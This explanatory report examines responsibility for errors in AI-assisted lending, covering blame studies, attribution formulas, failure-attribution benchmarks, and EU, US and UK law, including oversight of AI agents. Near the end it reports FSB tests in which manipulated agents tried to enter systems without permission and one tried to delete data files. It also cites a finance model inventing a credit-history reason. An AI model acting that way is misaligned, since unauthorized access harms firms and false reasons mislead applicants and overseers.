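Other research suggests otherwise. Nyilasy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff for the finding that people blame AI more than they blame a human for the same error. They also cite work by Crolic and colleagues on customers who get angry with chatbots.

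These results don't have to conflict with the loan experiments, because they address different questions. According to Nyilasy and colleagues, earlier studies mostly treated the human and the AI as separate, or the human as simply a recipient of the AI's output. People can judge an AI's error more harshly than a human's and still decide, when they have to divide the blame for one error between an AI and its human partner, that the human should have stopped it.

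A loan officer who reviews an AI's recommendations is somewhere between the two, because the officer receives the AI's output but can also reject it. The oil spill experiment suggests that people would hold the officer more responsible than the AI, since the officer makes the decision. *The blame game* (Schneider, 2023) also found more blame for the manager than for the AI when the two made business decisions jointly. Whether the AI could explain itself made no significant difference. This was a master's thesis, so it adds only a little support.

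The pattern might reverse at a bank where the AI approves loans and an employee only does the paperwork. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing cases where the AI has broad authority or where strict procedures limit the human.

### Defensive agreement with the AI

An officer who expects blame may decide differently to avoid it. One possibility is defensive agreement, in which the officer follows the AI because a mistake would be easier to defend, not because the AI is more likely to be right. Part of the blame for following a bad recommendation can fall on the AI, whereas an officer who overrides a good one is on record as having rejected the right answer.

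Suppose an AI system recommends releasing a payment, but the investigator thinks there is a 60% chance that it is fraudulent. Holding the payment is more likely to be right. However, the investigator expects 100 points of blame for holding an honest payment against the AI's advice, and only 50 for releasing a fraudulent one, because the AI recommended releasing it.

- Releasing the payment brings an expected 30 points of blame (60% of 50).
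- Holding it brings an expected 40 points (40% of 100).

At these levels of blame, it makes sense for the investigator to override the AI only if the chance of fraud is above about 67%. Below that, the investigator is safer releasing the payment, even if it is probably fraudulent.

The size of this effect depends on how much blame falls on the AI. If the AI gets less blame, so that the investigator expects 60 points of blame for following bad advice, the threshold drops to 62.5%. In the loan experiments, people put less responsibility on an AI partner than on a human one. An AI may therefore protect people from blame less than a colleague who gave the same advice, which would weaken defensive agreement. This is conjecture, because the experiments never compared someone who followed the AI with someone who overrode it, and they measured opinions rather than behavior.

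In lending, a wrong refusal stays hidden, but everyone can see when an officer approves a loan against the AI's recommendation and the borrower defaults. A cautious officer would therefore follow nearly every recommendation to refuse, but might feel free to override a recommendation to approve.

The officers at the Chinese lender, however, often approved loans that the AI had recommended refusing, and rarely refused loans it had recommended approving. Their approval targets may have mattered more to them than any fear of blame. Officers may be more likely to agree with the AI to avoid blame where a bank rewards them only for avoiding defaults.

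In the car-price experiment, people who held the AI more responsible also switched to more of its wrong answers. This is a little evidence that responsibility and deference go together, but the participants didn't face blame for misjudging a car's price.

Expecting blame could also make reviewers more careful. An officer who knows that a bad loan will count against them, whatever the AI recommended, has a reason to read the tax return. This works only if the officer has the return and enough time to read it. Otherwise, the same pressure may lead officers to refuse doubtful applicants or not report mistakes they find later. Nyilasy and colleagues list willingness to report errors among the behaviors researchers still need to study.

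Researchers could test for defensive agreement directly by showing people two versions of the same bad loan, one where the officer followed the AI and one where the officer overrode it, and asking them to rate the officer and the AI separately. They could then tell real loan officers how others would judge them and see whether the officers' decisions changed.

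## How to calculate each participant's contribution

People in the loan experiments divided responsibility by moving a slider. A bank can instead calculate each participant's causal share, which measures their contribution to an outcome rather than their blame. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate this share, and the results for the shop loan are very different.

Suppose the bad loan happened only because the clerk entered the wrong revenue, the AI system missed the error, and the loan officer approved the application.

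### Who could have stopped the loan

Under the counterfactual test, a participant caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened if that participant had acted differently. By this test, the clerk, the AI system and the officer each caused the shop loan. But suppose either of two officers could approve the loan alone, and both did. If only one had refused, the loan would still have been approved, so the test wrongly implies that neither officer caused it.

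Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, get around this problem by allowing other changes first:

Degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make this participant's action decisive. Anyone who did not contribute scores 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter's choice decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

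In the shop loan, k is 0 for the clerk, the AI system and the officer, so all three score 1. With two officers, one would have to refuse before the other's choice mattered, so each officer scores 1/2, while the clerk and the AI system still score 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1, which fits the view that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. But the scores reflect only how close each participant came to deciding the outcome, and Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

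The score also depends on which alternatives count as reasonable. Suppose the officer had four minutes to review the file and the screen didn't show the tax return. Someone who thinks a refusal was unrealistic in those conditions could exclude it from the calculation, which would lower the officer's score from 1 to 0.

This score doesn't depend on what the officer knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility across the situations that a person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. Their example is a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

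If the loan officer thought there was a 2% chance that a wrong figure would make this a bad loan, the officer's degree of blame is 0.02. If the officer should have opened the tax return and seen the figure of 480,000, the degree of blame is close to 1. The formula works with either assumption, so someone has to decide what the officer should have known.

### Dividing the loan into shares

The Shapley value divides a total among the people who produced it. According to Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008), the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, originally to share out the gains from cooperation. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses it to divide a group's blameworthiness.

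The Shapley calculation for the shop loan starts with a chain in which everyone acts correctly. Participants then switch, one at a time, to what they actually did. The bad loan happens only when the last participant switches, so that participant gets the whole effect for that order. Each participant's Shapley value is the average of its effects over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | Who completes the bad loan |
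|---|---|
| Clerk, AI, officer | Officer |
| AI, clerk, officer | Officer |
| Clerk, officer, AI | AI |
| Officer, clerk, AI | AI |
| AI, officer, clerk | Clerk |
| Officer, AI, clerk | Clerk |

Each participant comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 2/6, or 1/3.

With two officers, the four participants can join in 24 orders. If either officer can approve alone, an officer completes the bad loan only by joining after the clerk and the AI but before the other officer. This happens in two orders, so each officer's contribution is 2/24, or 1/12.

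| Approval rule | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| One officer approves | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Either of two officers can approve, and both do | Clerk and AI 1 each, officers 1/2 each | Clerk and AI 5/12 each, officers 1/12 each |
| Two officers must both approve, and both do | 1 each | 1/4 each |

When either officer can approve, adding a second careless officer cuts the officers' combined share from 1/3 to 1/6. A bank could also make its staff look more or less important just by changing how it counts participants. If it counts the software that reads documents and the model that scores them as two AI systems, and both had to fail, the clerk's and the officer's shares fall to 1/4 each, although neither did anything differently.

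*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* cites a 1985 proof by Young that only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the total and not depend on participants' names, and a participant who adds more to every group must get a larger share. These are sensible rules for dividing a fixed amount, but they don't show that responsibility is a fixed amount.

Neither calculation considers how serious each mistake was. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They write that each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but by their formula it is 1, because removing either load alone would have saved the porch. Each person's Shapley value is 1/2. Both methods give the two people equal scores, although one load was nine times as heavy as the other.

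### How much the decision depends on the AI

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's influence over many decisions. Their score is the share of uncertainty about the decision that remains after someone learns the AI's output:

Score = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final decision and Y is the AI's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is the sum of each possible result's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A decision with an even chance of approval or refusal has an entropy of 1, and one whose result is certain has an entropy of 0.

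Suppose the AI recommends approving half of all loans and refusing the other half, and the officer departs from its advice at random in 5% of cases. Half of the final decisions are still approvals, so H(Z) is 1. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 95% certainty, which leaves

H(Z | Y) = −(0.05 × log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 × log₂ 0.95) ≈ 0.29

The officer's score is therefore about 29%. The table gives the scores of other officers who also receive equal numbers of recommendations to approve and to refuse, and who depart from both kinds equally often.

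| Officer | Departs from the AI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0% | 0% |
| Corrects every AI error (2% of files) and changes nothing else | 2% | 14% |
| Departs at random | 5% | 29% |
| Agrees with the AI on 90 of 100 files | 10% | 47% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0% |

The score measures a reviewer's influence, whether or not they used it well. The perfect reviewer scores half as much as the one who departs from the AI's advice at random, and the one who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score. Officers A and B from the earlier example would both score 47%, although A made far more correct decisions.

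The score also depends on the mix of applications. If the AI recommends approving 90% of loans, random departures from its recommendations in 5% of cases produce a score of about 49% instead of 29%, because the decisions are easier to predict in advance and the same departures account for more of the remaining uncertainty. A manager comparing officers who handle different kinds of loans needs to allow for this difference.

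Douer and Meyer applied their model to a hypothetical weapon operator who had the final say on every target. When the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, even a perfectly rational operator scored below 20%. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading. In another calculation, where the automation was three times as good, the operator's score rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the operator weighed the costs of errors very differently. A loan officer with an approval target might score higher for a similar reason, even if the target makes the decisions worse.

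### Why the answers differ

For an officer who always follows the AI, the degree of responsibility for the shop loan is 1, the Shapley value is 1/3 and the information score is 0. These numbers are consistent because the officer could have stopped this loan, but across thousands of loans, the bank would have made the same decisions by following the AI automatically.

Douer and Meyer criticise the 1/(k + 1) formula because it evaluates one known set of past actions, while a system designer needs to know how much a person will contribute in future. But their score can't replace the formula in the investigation of a single loan, because it requires probabilities from many decisions and can mislead if the officer's habits or the AI system change in the meantime.

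The information score also leaves out the clerk. It compares the officer with everything on the AI's side, including the data the AI received, so it attributes the effects of the mistyped revenue to the AI.

None of the three calculations shows what anyone ought to have done. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) try to add this in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. They object that the Shapley value can blame people more simply because they contribute more. Their own rule applies to systems in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and passes doubtful cases to a person.

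- If a person deciding alone would have avoided the error, the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing on cases are responsible.
- If a person would have made the same error, that person is responsible for cases the AI passed on. The AI and the designer are responsible for the rest.

An officer deciding alone might well have lent to a shop with a stated revenue of 840,000. In that case, the rule holds the officer responsible if the AI passed the file on, and the AI and its designer responsible if it didn't. It again assigns no responsibility to the clerk. It also holds the officer responsible for an error they may have had no way to detect, so adding a standard of conduct doesn't guarantee that the standard is fair.

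These scores are safest to use for ranking participants. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that a score's exact value may mean little, even when the scores put causes in a sensible order. A Shapley value of 1/3 for the clerk therefore doesn't justify charging the clerk a third of the loss.

### What the bank has to record

To apply any of these measures, a bank needs records from before and after the AI system processed the file.

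| Record | Use in the shop loan |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | Compare the application form with the clerk's entry |
| Model version | Run the same model again with revenue of 480,000 |
| Output shown to the officer | Establish what advice the officer received, and calculate the information score |
| Time spent | Judge whether the officer could realistically have checked the tax return |
| Decision and reason | Distinguish an informed override from a guess |

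Researchers have proposed several systems for keeping such records. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) calls for a record of the policy version, the state of the system and any human override. *AuditWeave* (2026) links source documents, data transformations and model outputs in a single log that reveals later tampering. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) attaches evidence, a status and an owner to each claim in an AI's output. In the shop loan, it could mark the revenue as unverified and name the team that entered it.

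A secure log can still contain a wrong number. If the log starts after the clerk has mistakenly typed 840,000, and the bank hasn't kept the form, the records will make the shop look prosperous and the decision look sensible.

### Using AI to find the mistake

A bank could also ask an AI system to search its records for the source of an error. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) tested this on databases in which they had planted faults. In their main example, a company's daily revenue appears as $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message, because a table three steps earlier contains the previous day's exchange rates.

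On average, seven models found the source in 48% of runs. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, found it in 68.8%, and the weakest in 19.5%. On average, 18% of a model's correct answers were poorly supported because it had looked at less than half of the relevant evidence. All of these came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message. When a figure was wrong without any warning, as in the shop loan, all 105 correct answers had enough support. Accuracy fell as the source got further away and was close to zero at five steps, though few cases were that long.

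Other researchers have tested whether AI can find the mistake in a failed task that one or more AI agents carried out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports the best results from 2025 on a benchmark called Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on the same benchmark. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,140 longer runs, averaging 156 steps.

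| Test | Found who was responsible | Found the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short runs, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, long runs, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| LongRCA Bench, best method on all runs | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench, same method with GPT-5.6 Sol on 200 runs | 64.5% | 30.0% |

The result for long Who&When runs is imprecise because the published percentages imply there were only 28 of them. On LongRCA Bench, always naming the most common culprit for each type of task would have been right 40.3% of the time, so the 51.1% result is only 10.8 percentage points better than that simple method.

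People find this difficult too. When two annotators independently examined the same LongRCA run, they agreed on who was responsible in 66.1% of cases and on the exact step in 40.3%. In more than a third of cases, the steps they chose were over 20 apart.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to look for. LongRCA Bench defines the root cause as the earliest decisive error that nobody corrected, which in the shop loan is the clerk's entry. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the point at which failure became inevitable, which is the officer's approval, because until then the officer could still have refused. Two accurate tools using these definitions could therefore identify different people for the same loan.

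Tools that name a single step also work poorly when several mistakes combine. *AgentEval* (2026) reports that its method identified the wrong cause in 28% of cases, and that 41% of these errors occurred where separate failures affected the same step. The shop loan has the same structure, since the clerk's typing error and the AI's failure to detect it both affected what the officer saw on screen.

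## How law and supervisors assign responsibility

Laws, contracts and supervisors determine who must explain, correct or pay for a bad decision. Calculating who contributed to the decision doesn't settle who has those duties.

In the reverse of the shop loan example, a shop has revenue of 840,000, but a clerk swaps two digits and enters 480,000. The AI system recommends refusing the loan and the officer agrees. The owner loses a loan the shop could have repaid, and doesn't know why.

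### When a credit score counts as the decision

In the EU, the owner can turn to the main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR protects individuals, so these rights help an owner who trades in their own name, but not a limited company.

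When a bank refuses a loan, both the bank and the credit agency that supplied the score can deny that they made an automated decision. The bank can say that its loan officer decided, and the agency can say that it only produced a number and the bank decided what to do with it.

A lender turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets.

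The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, did not accept that only the lender had made a decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) applies the three conditions in Article 22 to the score itself:

- There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. It was common ground that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which the judges held was enough.
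- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

When a score plays a determining role in whether a bank lends, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The agency may produce it only under one of the three exceptions and must give the person an explanation.

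The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

The case then returned to the court in Wiesbaden. According to the law firm Michalsons, that court had to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* adds that the court had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal.

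An agency's legal duties therefore depend on how its customers use its scores. Suppose Bank A refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while Bank B phones all such applicants and refuses 55 of every 100. The score counts as a decision at Bank A but may not at Bank B. The agency might not know how each bank uses the score, and the CJEU set no refusal rate for deciding cases that fall between these two.

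### Does the ruling reach loan officers?

Some commentators think the judgment also covers bank staff who follow a score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* argues that human involvement made no difference because people followed SCHUFA's scores in almost all cases. Züger and colleagues also link the court's approach to reviewers who rubber-stamp recommendations.

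The judgment supports this only indirectly. The judges classified SCHUFA's score, rather than a bank employee's approval or refusal, as an automated decision. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that the bank's own act also fell under Article 22, to point out that the bank would still lack the information the applicant wanted. They did not decide how much a loan officer must do before a decision stops being automated.

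This matters most for banks that build their own models, as most banks in the ECB workshops had. The same company produces the score and makes the decision, so it can't claim that an outsider is keeping the method secret, and the gap that worried the judges hardly arises. An applicant could still argue that the bank's score is a decision under the court's broad definition, because officers almost always follow it.

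To answer that argument, a bank would need evidence of what its officers do. A low override rate wouldn't prove that they are rubber-stamping, since an officer who reads every file may agree with a good model 98% of the time. Evidence that officers spent 40 seconds on each file or had no access to the applicant's documents would weaken the bank's case more.

### Explaining a refusal

The duty to explain can apply even when little money is involved. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes a mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet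 had to do in practice.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

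Such an explanation could reveal the mistake about the shop. An owner who reads that the system used revenue of 480,000, and that 700,000 would have been enough, will see that something is wrong. The duty to explain therefore lets the person who knows the true figure check the data. It does not help catch errors in the applicant's favor, because someone who gets a loan on an inflated figure has little reason to ask how the bank reached its decision.

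Other parts of the GDPR also apply when a person makes the decision. The bank must keep personal data accurate and be able to show that it complies. It can't avoid these duties by proving which clerk made the typing error.

### The EU's rules for credit-scoring systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It makes an exception for AI used to detect financial fraud, such as a model that flags suspicious card payments. Models that score only companies also fall outside this category.

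The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both.

| Subject | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Train and test the system on suitable data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative input data, as far as it controls them |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it |
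| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs under its control |
| Information | Explain the system's accuracy and limits to deployers | Tell applicants that it uses the system |

The deployer's duty on input data doesn't mention accuracy, and one mistyped revenue figure may not make a bank's data irrelevant or unrepresentative. The GDPR's accuracy rule fits that mistake better.

Article 14 of the Act also covers automation bias. A provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. This requirement is fairly modest, because general warnings don't reliably help reviewers tell good advice from bad. A loan officer could be fully aware of automation bias and still approve the wrong loan. The requirement that overseers have authority and training may help more,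 provided the bank also gives them time and the documents they need.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when the decision isn't based solely on automated processing. A bank therefore couldn't refuse an explanation just because an officer made the final decision.

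The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for credit scoring and similar uses until as late as December 2027. Until the duties apply, an applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusal in America

American law gives credit applicants a right to reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. Telling someone only that they failed to reach the required score isn't specific enough. Small businesses have similar rights, so this law could help the shop owner even if the shop is a company.

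A reason can be specific without revealing the error. If the notice gives "insufficient revenue" as the reason, the owner may suspect a mistake or conclude that the bank only lends to larger shops. The lender doesn't have to say in the notice that its record shows 480,000.

Lenders that use language models may also struggle to give the true reason. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a model adapted for finance cited credit history although the prompt contained none. A bank that copied this into its notice would give a specific reason that could not have been correct.

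The CFPB warned lenders in 2022 that using a complicated algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons for denying credit. This duty comes from an act of Congress, so it remains even when the regulator has other priorities. Applicants can also sue for their losses, and an individual can win up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But they first have to discover that the reason was missing or false, and they have little cause to check a false reason that sounds plausible.

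### Named managers in Britain

These rights mostly bind the company and don't identify who within it is responsible. Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, by contrast, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulators can take action against the manager personally, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

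The regime also covers more junior staff. Each year, the bank must certify the fitness of staff in certain roles that could cause significant harm. Most other employees must follow conduct rules, which include acting with due skill, care and diligence. A loan officer who never opened a file could therefore be held responsible along with the senior manager.

Whether a manager took reasonable steps depends on what they knew and did, not on whether the bank made a bad loan. Suppose staff tell the head of lending that officers have four minutes per file and can't see the tax returns. If the head of lending does nothing, they would find it hard to claim they had taken reasonable steps. If they add a document check and test whether it works, they would have a good defence, even if a clerk's mistake still gets through.

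What counts as reasonable is less clear when a manager can't fully understand the system. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI. It wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on what senior managers must do to meet their duties when AI causes harm. The FCA had already said it would rely on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI.

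The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision of firms and its AI testing programmes. The examples help managers compare their own controls with those of other firms, but they are less useful than a rule to a manager who wants to know in advance whether a particular check will be enough.

### What American model guidance leaves out

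American bank supervisors issue guidance on model risk, meaning the losses that can follow when a bank relies on a wrong model or uses a model badly. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 version. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

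The guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring and the division of roles, and also applies to products that banks buy from suppliers. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition includes a decision tree that scores borrowers, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". As a result, the guidance can apply to only part of a loan decision. Suppose a language model misreads 480,000 on a tax return as 840,000 and passes the figure to a conventional scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model, which worked correctly, but not the language model that made the mistake. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers could miss the source of the error.

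Other laws still apply to generative AI despite the exclusion. An American bank that uses a language model to refuse a loan, for example, has to give specific reasons.

Even for conventional models, the guidance doesn't set enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for not following it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with complex models may need it too. The agencies also withdrew older material, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, and said they plan to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

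Agencies have a reasonable case for waiting, because detailed rules written in April might have been out of date by autumn. But banks meanwhile have to decide for themselves how to test the systems that are changing fastest, and examiners have less to cite if a bank does it badly.

### Approving outputs or answering for the process

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of 12 practices that addresses these newer systems. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes oversight as meaningful only when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An officer with an approval target might have the ability and authority to intervene but not the incentive.

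The draft lists six common forms of human oversight.

| Form | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person approves every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI in the loop | AI helps people to monitor other systems | Responding to automated alerts |
| Human on the loop | A person steps in periodically or when needed | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer gets frustrated |
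| Human in command | A person sets the system's limits and degree of freedom | Supervising highly autonomous agents |
| Kill switch | A person can stop or restrict the system | Shutting down algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | A customer can appeal to a person | Challenging a loan refusal |

For agents, the draft puts more weight on setting limits than on approving individual decisions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes this to scale, since an agent may take many steps and can make a mistake at any of them. If an agent took 40 steps on each of 500 loan files a day, checking all 20,000 steps for 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours, which is a day's work for about 21 people working eight hours each.

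*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that Bank of England and FSB executives think having people oversee individual outputs is not enough to manage the risks of generative AI. In their view, a firm must make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would have before it used AI.

Their argument fits errors that show up only across many files, such as a salesperson's figures clustering just above a cutoff. Someone responsible for the whole process can look for such patterns. That person can also change what the officer sees, which the officer usually can't. If the bank blames only the officer for a bad approval, the next officer will work with the same incomplete screen.

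Still, there are good reasons to keep people reviewing individual cases. The owner of the refused shop needs someone who can reopen the file, which the GDPR sometimes guarantees. Officers can also learn things that aren't in the data, and some do correct an algorithm's mistakes. A person who stops a fraudulent payment prevents the loss, while holding a manager accountable afterward can only help decide who bears it.

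The FSB's draft combined the two approaches. It included human approval for high-risk actions and transactions above a certain value, and limits on agents' direct access to payment systems. It also recommended investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. Even where machines do most of the monitoring, firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability".

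The final version appeared on 15 October 2026. It calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). If a trigger selected 2% of the 20,000 steps in the example, reviewing each for five minutes would take about 33 hours, or a day's work for four or five people. A trigger based on low confidence would probably miss the shop with inflated revenue, while one based on loan size might catch it.

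The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms adapt personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It explained that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change also avoids the misleading idea that an agent can be held responsible as an employee can. A bank can discipline an employee, and a regulator can ban one from the industry, but neither penalty works on software.

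The 12 practices remain voluntary. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes them as a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size and risks. The final report also describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

### Two Sigma's unguarded models

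A settlement with the investment manager Two Sigma shows how a regulator can hold a firm responsible for a process that failed to stop one person's changes to computer models that guide investments. The case did not involve chatbots or agents.

In March 2019, employees warned that many people at the firm could change the models' parameters without review or approval. Senior management didn't immediately fix the problem, according to Investment Executive's account of the regulator's order. Between November 2021 and August 2023, one employee used this access to make unapproved changes.

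That employee was Jian Wu, a senior vice president who built models. Carlton Fields' *Builder of investment models deviates from blueprint* describes dozens of unauthorised changes that affected 14 live models. Wu or Wu's subordinates had developed all 14.

Wu made some of the changes directly in the database that held the parameters, where nobody noticed them. For others, Wu filed the requests that the firm required. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* quotes the regulator's finding that Wu knew these requests "would not be substantively reviewed or questioned". A person therefore approved some of the changes, but that approval offered no real protection.

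Two Sigma began monitoring the database in August 2023 and found the changes, almost two years after they had started and more than four years after the warning.

The changes to the models led to investments that would not otherwise have been made. Some clients' funds and accounts earned over $400 million more than they should have, while others earned $165 million less. Clients as a group were at least $235 million better off, so a calculation based on total profit would have found no harm. But an adviser owes a duty to each client, and one client's unexpected gain doesn't compensate another for a loss.

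In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) announced a settlement with two companies in the Two Sigma group. It charged them with breaching their duties to clients by failing to reasonably address known weaknesses in their models, and with related compliance and supervision failures. It separately charged them with breaking a rule that protects whistleblowers. The companies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

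Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation, then agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, for a total of $255 million before legal fees.

Two Sigma dismissed Wu in 2024. Foley's *Parallel SEC criminal actions have not gone away* (2025) reports that an indictment charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors allege that Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm discovered the scheme, and that Wu used some of the pay from the firm to buy a Manhattan apartment worth several million dollars.

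The criminal charges concern Wu's conduct, while the SEC's case concerns the firm's failure to act after its own staff had warned it of the weakness. Both can succeed in full, because proving that Wu deceived the firm doesn't excuse the firm for ignoring the weakness. The SEC settled with the companies, not with the managers who received the warning. Under a regime like Britain's, a regulator could more easily have asked which manager was responsible for access to the models and what that manager did after March 2019.

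### Who bears the loss when a supplier's AI is wrong

At Two Sigma, an employee changed models that the firm had built itself. Many lenders buy their AI from a vendor, and their contract determines how much of a loss they can pass on to that vendor.

The FSB's draft suggests that a bank's contract with a supplier give the bank rights to information, access and audits, and cover data quality, business continuity and how to end the arrangement. The bank also needs to know when the supplier updates a model or adds AI to a service that didn't previously use it. The documents AI developers publish about their models may not help much, because they are rarely written for finance and may not explain how to connect a model safely to a bank's systems.

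Such terms make it easier to find an error, but they don't necessarily make the supplier pay for it. Suppose a bank buys software that reads tax returns. The software misreads 150 of 10,000 returns, and as a result the bank makes 60 bad loans and loses 3 million.

- If the contract promises 98% accuracy, the supplier has kept its promise, because it got 98.5% right. The bank bears the whole loss.
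- If the contract promises 99%, the supplier has broken it. But if the contract also limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of 400,000, the bank still bears 2.6 million.

The supplier can argue for such a limit on its liability because it can't see what the bank does with each figure, and a bank might use cheap software to approve very large loans without checking anything. A supplier that had to cover all the losses would charge far more or refuse to sell to banks. But a supplier that risks only a year's fees has less reason to prevent errors that cost its customers many times as much.

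A small lender may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but it can still decide how much to rely on the software. For example, it can check the software's figures against the tax returns before making its largest loans. Without such checks, a low price for the software may just mean that the lender has taken on more of the risk.

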